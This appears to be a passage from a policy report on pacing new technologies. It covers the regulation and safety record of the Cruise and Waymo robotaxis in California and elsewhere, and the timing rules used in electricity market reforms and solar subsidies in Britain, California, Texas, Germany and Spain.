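Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for it in June 2022. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour. The city had asked the commission to require proof of safety first and to expand service in steps (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC*, 2023). By then, the city's fire department had logged 55 cases that year of self-driving cars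 getting in the way of emergency crews.

The next day several Cruise cars stopped for 15 minutes at a junction in the North Beach neighbourhood, according to ABC7 News. On 17 August a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, injuring the car's passenger. While it investigated, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet of 400, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reports the cut, but its headline credits the order to the city, which had no such power. The DMV had slowed the rollout little more than a week after another state body sped it up.

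On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the initial collision. In meetings with the DMV and NHTSA, staff said nothing about the dragging and relied on a video to show it. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's staff recalled playing the full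 video over a poor internet connection, and the investigators couldn't establish which version the DMV saw. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive them. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, objected that the firm's clients included GM and that its report covered none of GM's internal discussions (Smith (2024)). Cruise later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had given NHTSA a written report that left out the dragging, with intent to influence the investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

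The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and it had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date and returned Cruise to the first permit stage. The company could still test with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

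Some warning signs appeared before Cruise's suspension. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used data from the companies' early driverless service and found that Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human-driven ride-hail cars in San Francisco, while Waymo's crashed less often. The study covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and came out after the suspension, but the DMV and CPUC already had most of the data. The fire department's complaints and the stalled cars also suggested that Cruise's software handled unusual scenes badly.

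Regulators got no warning from the number of injured pedestrians. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But average human drivers in Waymo's cities would injure about 1.7 pedestrians over that distance, so they would have an 18% chance of injuring none.

None of these signals revealed the specific fault, and the smaller fleet still ran the faulty software. Once the fault was known, though, the DMV did not need to wait for a second crash. Every Cruise car ran similar software, so one crash with a well-understood cause was evidence about the whole fleet, whereas one bad human driver is not evidence about other drivers.

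### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published their first peer-reviewed comparison of the company's self-driving cars with human drivers, covering 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had. A second paper in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types.

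Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It counts the crashes in its mandatory reports to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For comparison, it uses police records and traffic estimates for ordinary cars in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The counts below are based on the differences it publishes between its cars and human drivers.

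| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Three is a small number, but even the top of its 95% confidence range, about 8.8, would be 85% below the human figure. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, since human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance at the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock.

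Waymo's largest improvement in crashes between vehicles was at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against 404 for human drivers. The improvement in rear-end crashes was only 48%. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of human drivers'.

The mix of crashes affects how well minor crashes predict severe ones. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious crashes, and chance alone would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time. A regulator who relied on the human ratio would have overestimated the number of serious Waymo crashes.

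Critics object that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on traffic as it is, and that nobody has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed the difference in car age by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Drunk drivers can't account for the remaining gap either. If excluding them cut the human rate of serious crashes by a third, Waymo's rate would still be 92% lower.

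People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts for this by assuming that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the benchmark and makes its own cars look better. Without the adjustment, the benchmark falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%.

Waymo's role in measuring its own safety is a more serious concern. Anyone can download the crash reports behind its figures, but the mileage comes from the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with the improvements at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, but the method can't show whether the cars crash less often overall.

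The results also apply only to the kinds of driving the cars have done. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 95% figure doesn't show how safe Waymo's cars are there.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's standing order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops driving. The crash must also meet a condition such as an inflated airbag, a towed vehicle, damage above a set cost, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo, which filed about two-thirds of the reports, more than doubled its mileage over the same period, so the increase is not evidence of greater danger. NHTSA also changed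 the order in June 2025 to exclude more minor crashes, which would have changed the count even if the fleet had stayed the same.

This data usually leaves out cars that block an ambulance without touching anything. In March 2026, a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, The Verge Today reported. Fire crews' logs are a useful signal because the crews are well placed to count such cases and have no reason to protect the company. But some crews may report every delay and others only the worst.

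California long relied on disengagements, occasions when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Companies decide which of these to count, and a cautious driver who takes over early makes the car look worse. Still, very large differences can be informative. After the Tempe crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona had struggled to go 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California. Cars with no driver produce no takeovers, and the older Californian rules didn't require a company with a deployment permit to report disengagements or crashes to the DMV. A company therefore had to report less once it could expose the most people to risk. The revised rules replace much of the old reporting with counts of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with the miles driven.

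Cameras on school buses in Austin provided a better early warning. By the school district's count, they recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times between August and late November 2025. Nobody was hurt, but a child stepping out from behind a bus could easily have been. The district collected this evidence without Waymo's help. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December to update their software, but the district continued to record violations. The count would be even more useful if anyone knew how many stopped buses the cars had encountered.

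The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a danger that depends on fleet size. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked for help at once that requests piled up and cars stood still in the road. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

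A test with ten cars would never have produced that queue, and the average number of stalls per million miles would barely have reflected it. A regulator would need to know how many requests remote staff can handle at once, and to have companies rehearse a blackout before they add cars. The frequency of ordinary requests for help is also a sign of how much a car can do alone. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote assistance 2–4% of the time. California now sets standards for remote staff, but companies don't routinely publish how often those staff step in.

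### Restricting the cars instead of banning them

The DMV proposed its revised rules in April 2025, changed the text twice after public comments and adopted the rules a year later. The rules explicitly allow the department to restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

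Waymo soon became a test of the new system. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the CPUC allowed the company to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego. But its cars had trouble with freeway roadworks. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June after more than a dozen of its cars drove into closed work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered another closed zone on 5 November, and that one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic the next day.

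On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. They can still use other streets, and the company can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to freeways without a driver. Waymo also paused freeway service in Phoenix, Austin and Miami, so California's decision affected riders in states that had issued no such order.

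The DMV handled this much better than it handled Cruise. It acted within six days, before anyone was hurt, and restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. It treated the failure of an earlier repair as a signal, which makes sense even without a reliable incident rate. But it hasn't published how many incursions trigger a restriction or what standard a company must meet to have one lifted. As a result, Waymo can't predict when it will resume that driving, and outsiders can't judge whether the DMV would treat another company the same way.

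### Britain and Wuhan

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average human driver. This addresses the complaint that Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, but officials must still work out how often careful drivers crash. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. Taxi-like services need consent from the local licensing authority, and San Francisco had no such power in 2023. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots before then. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) lists London among the places where Waymo planned to launch in 2026.

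The Chinese company Baidu began charging for fully driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022, with five cars limited to daytime operation in an area of 13 square kilometres. By 2024 it had more than 400 cars there. The city widened the limits in stages, as California does, but it also wanted to build up a local industry and could open new districts quickly. China publishes nothing comparable to NHTSA's crash reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the service's safety record justified how fast it grew.

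### The case for deploying sooner

A slow rollout can also lead to injuries. In San Francisco, human drivers have about six more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars do. If permit delays kept Waymo from driving ten million miles there, and average human drivers drove those miles instead, there would be about 60 more injury crashes. The actual number depends on who would have driven instead and how many passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.

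In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across the 500 possible futures they modeled, the early start saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them, and in the long term in every one. In some, the difference was more than half a million lives.

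Most of that gain can't come directly from cars that are only 10% safer. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and self-driving cars take over a tenth of the miles. Cars that are 10% safer would save 4,000 lives in ten years, while cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600 in one year. Early deployment saves so many lives in the model because the cars improve as they drive more, and because more people are already using them when they become much safer. If companies could learn as quickly from simulations or supervised driving, waiting would cause far fewer deaths.

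Regulators also couldn't check the 10% threshold by counting deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's method, that would take more than 200 years at the four million miles a week that Waymo has reported. The dilemma never really arose with Waymo, because its injury rate was already 80% below the human benchmark in the first peer-reviewed comparison.

Kalra and Groves acknowledge that early crashes could turn the public against the technology and undo the benefit of starting early. Cruise's collapse makes that worry credible for a single company, but Waymo kept operating in the same city, and its driverless mileage there grew from 5.9 million miles in June 2024 to 82.4 million two years later.

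## Electricity reforms: fixed dates, conditions and self-adjusting tariffs

Governments that opened electricity to competition had to decide when each group of customers could choose a supplier and when the old price controls would end. Britain set dates in advance, California made the end of its controls depend mainly on a condition, and Texas used a date or a condition, whichever came first. Germany later came closest to an automatic pace rule, with a solar subsidy that fell faster when people installed too many panels. These reforms matter here mainly as examples of different ways to time a change, though electricity also limits AI directly, since new data centres may have to wait for a grid connection.

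### Competition in place of monopoly

For most of the twentieth century, a single company in each area typically generated electricity, ran the wires and sold the power. American regulators set its prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investments, so the company had little reason to cut costs. Reformers argued that only the wires had to be a monopoly. They separated power stations from the wires, created wholesale markets in which generators offer power hour by hour, and let new retailers compete for customers.

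Generators can easily exploit such a market when supply is tight. Storing electricity in bulk was very expensive, and households paid the same price whatever power cost that hour, so they had no reason to use less during a shortage. Suppose demand is 10,000 megawatts (MW) and the power stations in working order can produce 10,500. A company that owns 1,000 MW of that can ask almost any price, because its rivals can produce only 9,500. On a mild day when demand is 7,000 MW, it can't do this, because its rivals can meet all the demand without it.

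### Britain's dates

Britain opened its retail electricity market in stages, starting with the largest customers. From April 1990, about 5,000 sites with a peak demand above 1 MW could choose their supplier. Sites above 100 kilowatts (kW) followed in April 1994, and about 26 million homes and small businesses followed between September 1998 and May 1999. The customers best able to protect their own interests went first, and suppliers knew years ahead when the next group would be able to choose.

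The timetable had no rule for responding to problems in the earlier stages. The 1994 opening caused serious metering and billing problems. The last stage was due to begin in April 1998 but started five months late because the computer systems weren't ready, so even a fixed date could be postponed when the problem was obvious enough.

Weak competition among generators did not delay Britain's electricity reforms. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) cites earlier research showing that Britain's two largest generators held back coal-fired plants while newcomers ran more expensive gas-fired ones. David Newbery and Michael Pollitt estimated in 1997 that restructuring and privatisation had cut the cost of generation by about 5%, but that shareholders had received more than the whole gain and consumers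 had lost.

### California's condition

California passed its reform law in 1996 and opened its market in spring 1998. The utilities had expensive nuclear plants and long-term contracts whose costs they could not recover at competitive prices. The state therefore froze retail prices, after a 10% cut for households and small businesses. Each utility could use the difference between the frozen price and the wholesale price to pay off those old costs. Its freeze would end when it had recovered them, or in March 2002 at the latest.

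Suppose the frozen price left a utility $60 to buy each megawatt-hour of power. When the wholesale price was $30, the utility could put the remaining $30 towards its old investments. In August 2000 the wholesale price averaged $166, so the utility would have lost $106 on every megawatt-hour and moved further from the end of the freeze. The condition for ending the freeze depended on the utilities' finances, not on whether the wholesale market worked, so the market's failure kept the freeze in place.

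San Diego's utility met the condition in mid-1999 by paying off its old costs, so the freeze ended there and its customers began to pay prices that followed the wholesale market. Nobody yet knew how that market would behave when power was scarce. Customers' bills roughly doubled in the summer of 2000, and the state legislature capped them again in September.

Power became scarce that summer. Total demand in August and September was only 6% higher than a year earlier, according to Borenstein and colleagues, but average imports from neighbouring states fell from 6,764 MW to 3,627 MW. California's own fossil-fuel plants, nearly all of them gas-fired, had to raise their average output from 5,690 MW to 10,007 MW. The prices of gas and pollution permits were also rising. Owners of the gas-fired plants were now often in the position of the company in the example above, and could raise prices without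 colluding.

Households outside San Diego saw none of this in their bills and had no reason to cut back. The utilities bought most of their power at short notice, with few long-term contracts to protect them. In a later comparison, Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia found that such long-term commitments did much to hold down prices in New England and the mid-Atlantic states.

By January 2001 the utilities were running out of money, and generators were reluctant to sell to them on credit. The state began buying power on their behalf, but rolling blackouts still occurred on several days between January and May. Pacific Gas & Electric, the largest utility, filed for bankruptcy in April. Only the federal regulator could control wholesale prices, and it didn't limit them across the western states until June. Prices then fell sharply, but it is hard to say how much the limit contributed,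 because gas had also become cheaper, consumers were saving power and the state had signed long-term contracts.

### What the market data showed beforehand

To find out how much of the increase came from market power, Borenstein and colleagues estimated the competitive price for each hour from June 1998 to October 2000. They ranked California's fossil-fuel plants by running cost, simulated random breakdowns 100 times for every hour, and took the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, which would roughly equal the price in a competitive market. The table splits wholesale spending from June to October of each year, in millions of dollars. "Competitive rents" are the profits that cheaper plants would earn even without market power, since every seller receives the same price.

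| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | Share of the increase, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive production costs | 715 | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Competitive rents | 532 | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Added by market power | 425 | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |
| Total | 1,672 | 2,041 | 8,977 | |

Spending would therefore have more than doubled between 1999 and 2000 even in a perfectly competitive market. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the third row also includes mistakes and confusion. Two of them had roles in the market they studied. Wolak chaired the grid operator's market surveillance committee, and Borenstein sat on the board of the state's power exchange.

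Mansur objects in *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* that the usual method ignores how hard it is to start and stop power stations. In the mid-Atlantic market, the usual method put actual production costs 13–21% above the competitive level, and Mansur's correction reduced that to 3–8%. The Californian estimate is less vulnerable to this objection because wasted production there came to about $347 million in the summer of 2000. Even if a correction removed that entire amount, more than $4 billion of the figure in the third row would remain.

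The market had shown the same weakness in its first summer. Market power accounted for 39% of wholesale spending in August 1998, and in July the price of one kind of reserve power had briefly hit $9,999 per MW. An official committee that included Wolak reported that year on problems in the reserve markets. But market power's share of spending over the whole summer fell from 25% in 1998 to 19% in 1999, and in winter it was close to zero. A regulator who watched the yearly trend would have seen an improvement just before the crisis. *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2000) estimated the average effect of market power on the cost of power up to then at about 16%, which does not suggest an emergency.

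The relationship between demand and mark-ups was more informative. Borenstein and colleagues found that mark-ups rose with the demand on California's own fossil-fuel plants, and that this relationship was not dramatically different in 2000 from the two previous years. The plants spent far more hours under heavy demand in 2000. Regulators could have used the mark-ups from the tightest hours of 1998 as a leading indicator, to estimate what would happen in a summer with few imports, but the law did not tie any action to them.

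After California's electricity crisis, other states postponed or repealed their reform plans, whether or not their own markets had the same flaws, among them Arkansas, Nevada, New Mexico and Oklahoma. California itself suspended retail choice in September 2001, while Pennsylvania and Texas continued with their reforms.

### Texas: 36 months or 40%

Texas opened its retail electricity market in January 2002. The Texas Utilities Code's *Price to Beat* section required each incumbent retailer to charge households and small businesses 6% less than in 1999, adjusted for fuel costs. The incumbent had to charge exactly this price, so new companies could win customers by undercutting it. It could offer either group other prices after 36 months, or sooner if rivals had signed up customers accounting for 40% of the power that group used in its area before competition began. The test counted power rather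 than customers, so one busy restaurant could count for as much as several small shops.

An incumbent could have gained its freedom early by giving customers away to meet the test, so the law barred incumbents from swapping customers with rivals or encouraging them to leave. It also fixed the baseline at consumption in 2000, so that later changes in demand wouldn't move the trigger, and required procedures for the regulator to accept or reject an incumbent's claim within 30 days. Few of the adaptive rules that governments have tried define the measurement and guard against cheating so carefully.

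For small businesses in the Dallas area, the condition was met in December 2003, about a year before the fixed date would have freed the incumbent to offer other prices. For households, the fixed date arrived before the condition was met. Incumbents still had to offer the regulated price alongside any others until it expired on 1 January 2007, according to the Public Utility Commission of Texas's *Expired Price to Beat Tariffs for Affiliated Retail Electric Providers*.

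Texas also avoided California's frozen price. An incumbent could request an adjustment for fuel costs up to twice a year, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas tied the adjustment to the average price of gas for delivery over the next 12 months. This protected retailers from the losses that ruined California's utilities, but it passed on to households the rise in gas prices after 2002. Incumbents had much less reason to request an adjustment when gas became cheaper.

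A 40% market share is better evidence of retail competition than a utility's recovery of old costs, but it doesn't show that the electricity supply is reliable. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations and gas wells across Texas. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. Regulators had not made generators prepare adequately for such cold, but retail competition was not the obvious cause of the blackouts. Measures of customer switching would not have revealed the generators' poor preparation.

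### Costs fell more clearly than prices

American states opened their electricity markets at different times, and some never did. This gives researchers comparison groups, which they lacked for the 1992 drug-review law because it applied to the whole country at once.

Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram (2007) studied large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. Private utilities in states that were restructuring cut their labour and other non-fuel expenses by 3–5% compared with private utilities elsewhere, and by 6–12% compared with publicly and cooperatively owned plants. Their fuel efficiency did not clearly improve. Most of the savings came before competition had fully arrived, so the prospect of it was enough to change how companies ran their plants.

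Independent companies bought almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors. Lucas Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that followed were associated with a 10% increase in reactors' output, mainly because shutdowns for refuelling and repairs became shorter. They valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. Catherine Hausman (2014) found no deterioration in safety records after the sales, and some improvement, although shorter shutdowns might have meant less careful maintenance. Serious accidents are too rare for such records to show whether the risk of one changed.

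Steve Cicala (2022) compared areas that adopted wholesale electricity markets between 1999 and 2012 with areas that hadn't yet done so, using hourly data on demand and on power stations' costs and output. Markets reduced production costs by about 5%. Areas traded more electricity with each other, and grid operators ran expensive plants less often when cheaper ones were available. He measured production costs, so generators could have kept the savings as profit.

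Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal found that this is largely what happened. They used data from 1994 to 2016 to compare states that deregulated with states that kept traditional regulation. Mark-ups rose by more than costs fell, so consumers paid more. Price comparisons are harder to interpret than cost comparisons, because many of the states that deregulated already had high prices and relied heavily on gas. Borenstein and Bushnell showed in 2015 that changes in gas prices explain much of the difference between the two groups over time. There is good evidence that production became more efficient, but little to support a regulator's promise of lower bills.

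### Germany's breathing cap

Germany promised owners of new solar panels a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for each kilowatt-hour for 20 years. Electricity consumers paid the extra cost through a surcharge on their bills. The tariff depended on when the owner connected the panels, so the government could slow adoption by cutting it for new owners without breaking its promises to earlier ones.

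The cuts could not keep up with the market. *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in Germany 2016* (Altenhöfer-Pflaum and Horbelt, 2020) shows that the price of a home system fell by 60% between 2008 and 2012, from €4,359 to €1,751 per kW. An early automatic rule adjusted the tariff once a year. The 5.2 gigawatts (GW) installed in the 12 months to September 2011 triggered a 15% cut on 1 January 2012, according to PV Tech's *Germany set for 15% FiT cut in 2012*.

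Owners knew about the cut well in advance, and they registered 2,983 MW in December 2011 alone, 40% of the year's total, according to the industry association BSW-Solar's *Entwicklung des deutschen PV-Marktes* (2013). There had been a similar rush in June 2010. Many of the systems registered in these rushes were not on a roof. As the governing parties complained in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechtsrahmens für Strom aus solarer Strahlungsenergie* (2012), buyers often connected new panels to something like a light bulb to qualify for the higher tariff.

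That bill proposed to cut the tariff by a fixed 0.15 cents every month and to let ministers change the pace by decree. A parliamentary committee replaced both provisions with a formula, soon known as the "breathing cap", in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (2012). After negotiations between the two houses of parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Vermittlungsausschusses* (2012) set a target corridor of 2,500–3,500 MW a year and ended support for new systems once the national total passed 52,000 MW.

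| New installations, as a yearly rate | Cut in the tariff each month |
|---|---|
| Over 7,500 MW | 2.8% |
| 6,500–7,500 MW | 2.5% |
| 5,500–6,500 MW | 2.2% |
| 4,500–5,500 MW | 1.8% |
| 3,500–4,500 MW | 1.4% |
| 2,500–3,500 MW (the target) | 1.0% |
| 2,000–2,500 MW | 0.75% |
| 1,500–2,000 MW | 0.5% |
| 1,000–1,500 MW | None |
| Under 1,000 MW | None, and a single rise of 1.5% |

The regulator recalculated the cut every three months. To set it for February to April 2013, it took installations from July to December 2012, which BSW-Solar lists month by month:

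543 + 329 + 981 + 612 + 435 + 330 = 3,230 MW

Doubling this gives a yearly rate of 6,460 MW, so the tariff fell by 2.2% a month. For a home system of up to 10 kW, the tariff went from 17.02 cents in January to 15.92 cents in April. With the standard cut of 1% a month, it would have been 16.51 cents. An owner who sold 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year would lose about €27 a year from the difference, or €530 over 20 years, on a system costing around €8,500.

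The response also came late. Installations in December had already fallen to 330 MW, a yearly rate of 3,960 MW, which would have required a cut of only 1.4%. But a single winter month is a poor guide to a full year. From August 2013 the formula used installations over the previous 12 months, which made it steadier but slower to respond.

### From too many panels to too few

Owners installed a record 7.6 GW in 2012, more than twice the top of the corridor. They installed 4.3 GW in the first half, as PV Tech's *Germany installs record amount of PV in 1H’12* (2012) reports, much of it just before new rules took effect. Most of the year's total came before the formula's first adjustment in November, so it is unfair to blame the formula for the record.

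The environment ministry quickly claimed success. In SEIA's *Germany Added Record Solar Panels in 2012 Even as Subsidies Cut*, the ministry's spokesman cites a 66% fall in fourth-quarter installations compared with a year earlier. That comparison is misleading because the fourth quarter of 2011 included the December rush. Installations in October and November 2012 were only about 9% lower than in the same months of 2011, before the rush.

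The formula did make rushes less worthwhile. Owners who missed the end of 2011 got a 15% lower tariff, while a month's delay under the formula reduced the tariff by at most 2.8%. There was no rush in the fourth quarter of 2012, and 3.3 GW was installed in 2013, inside the corridor. In July of that year, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Reform of photovoltaics support proves a great success* (2013) forecast that solar power would need no tariff from 2017 or 2018. The tariffs in this table are for small roof systems connected in January.

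| Year | New capacity | Price of a home system, per kW | Tariff per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.4 GW | €2,842 | 39.1 cents |
| 2011 | 7.5 GW | €2,147 | 28.7 cents |
| 2012 | 7.6 GW | €1,751 | 24.4 cents |
| 2013 | 3.3 GW | €1,698 | 17.0 cents |
| 2014 | 1.9 GW | €1,640 | 13.7 cents |
| 2015 | 1.5 GW | €1,456 | 12.6 cents |

Installations kept falling after 2013 because the tariff fell faster than the price of panels. Between 2013 and 2015 the tariff dropped by 26% and the price of a home system by 14%. Prices fell more slowly partly because European trade measures set a minimum price for panels from China. The formula could not adjust for this because its only input was megawatts.

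Parliament narrowed the corridor to 2,400–2,600 MW in 2014 and halved the standard cut. In 2015 the regulator counted only 1,437 MW of installations over 12 months and, as Recharge reported, tariffs stopped falling for the first time. They didn't rise, because installations would have had to fall below 1,000 MW. Installations therefore stayed at about 60% of the corridor's lower limit in 2016 as well, while the formula left tariffs unchanged. The formula was already lopsided in its 2012 form, when it could cut the tariff by up to 29% in a year but raise it by no more than 6%.

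*Responsive feed-in tariff adjustment to dynamic technology development*, by Grau (2014), simulated weekly installations of small German systems under different rules. According to the summary in DIW Berlin's *Assessment and Further Development of the Renewable Energy Act*, installations came closest to the target when tariffs were adjusted frequently and buyers had a short period in which they could still qualify for the old tariff. Both changes are sensible, but the model covered systems that take only weeks to plan and install. A rule for projects that take years would always react to decisions investors had made long before.

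Germany abandoned the breathing cap when the government's aims changed. Parliament dropped the 52,000 MW limit in 2020, shortly before the country reached it. In 2022, when Germany wanted solar power as fast as possible, it raised tariffs and stopped using the formula. Since February 2024, tariffs for new systems have followed a fixed timeline, falling by 1% every six months regardless of how many people install them.

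### A year's notice in Spain, and steps in California

Spain's rule was triggered early in the boom but didn't stop it. A decree of May 2007 offered up to 44 cents per kilowatt-hour and set a target of 371 MW. Once installations reached 85% of the target, the government had to set a closing date for the tariff at least 12 months away. Installations reached that level within months, and the government chose the end of September 2008, which gave developers a year to build as much as they could at the old tariff. By the end of 2008 Spain had about 3,400 MW, nine times the target. A new decree capped later additions at around 500 MW a year, and installations almost stopped in 2009. Unlike Germany, Spain also cut payments to plants it had already approved, which led to dozens of international arbitration claims.

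China had a similar rush in 2016, before a tariff cut on 1 January 2017. It added 34.54 GW that year, more than twice as much as in 2015, according to EurObserv'ER's *Photovoltaic Barometer 2017* (2017). A rush can also happen without a price cut. German owners connected 441 MW in December 2016, about four times the usual monthly amount, because larger systems would have to compete in auctions from January.

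The California Solar Initiative, which began in 2007, made this kind of rush much less of a problem by tying its rebate cuts to the capacity people applied for instead of to dates. The rebate for households started at $2.50 per watt and fell in steps to $0.20. Each step covered a set number of megawatts in each utility's area, and the rebate dropped when applications had filled it. A public website called the Trigger Tracker showed how much of each step was left. People could hurry to apply before a drop, but only until the step was full, so a rush couldn't run far past the target. When panels became cheaper, the steps filled sooner and the rebate fell sooner, so no one had to forecast prices. If demand was weak, the rebate stayed where it was, and the program had no way to raise it.

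Utilities moved through the steps at different times, which let Jonathan Hughes and Molly Podolefsky (2015) compare households facing different rebates in the same period. They estimated that there would have been 58% fewer installations without the rebates, so the program strongly influenced the speed of adoption.

Paying upfront probably helped. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025) estimates that German homeowners from 2012 to 2021 valued each euro of discounted future benefit at only 67 cents. It calculates that upfront grants could have achieved the same adoption for 36% less, saving about €2.7 billion. A government that paces adoption through payments far in the future therefore has to change them by more than it would change upfront payments to get the same response.

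### Megawatts and harm

Germany's corridor and Spain's target were both set in megawatts, but governments worried mostly about cost. The German bill of March 2012 estimated that the systems installed in 2011 alone would cost consumers €1.6 billion a year more than the market value of their power. Payments last 20 years, so the total would be about €32 billion if the gap stayed the same.

A megawatt connected in 2013 cost consumers far less than one connected in 2010, because the tariff had fallen by more than half. The environment ministry expected all of 2013's expansion to add less than 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to the surcharge. If the aim was to limit cost, the corridor should have widened as tariffs fell, but parliament narrowed it. Germany therefore installed fewer panels when they were cheap than when they were expensive. The early spending did have some benefit, since German demand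 helped manufacturers around the world expand and lower their prices, but the formula didn't include that either.

The corridor also did not address a danger to the grid. The European grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz, which rises slightly when supply exceeds demand. Technical rules had required many German solar systems to switch off if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few such systems, but once they totalled many gigawatts, a small disturbance on a sunny day could have made them all switch off at once. The European grid had only about 3,000 MW in reserve for sudden losses, and Germany had more than that in solar panels by 2007.

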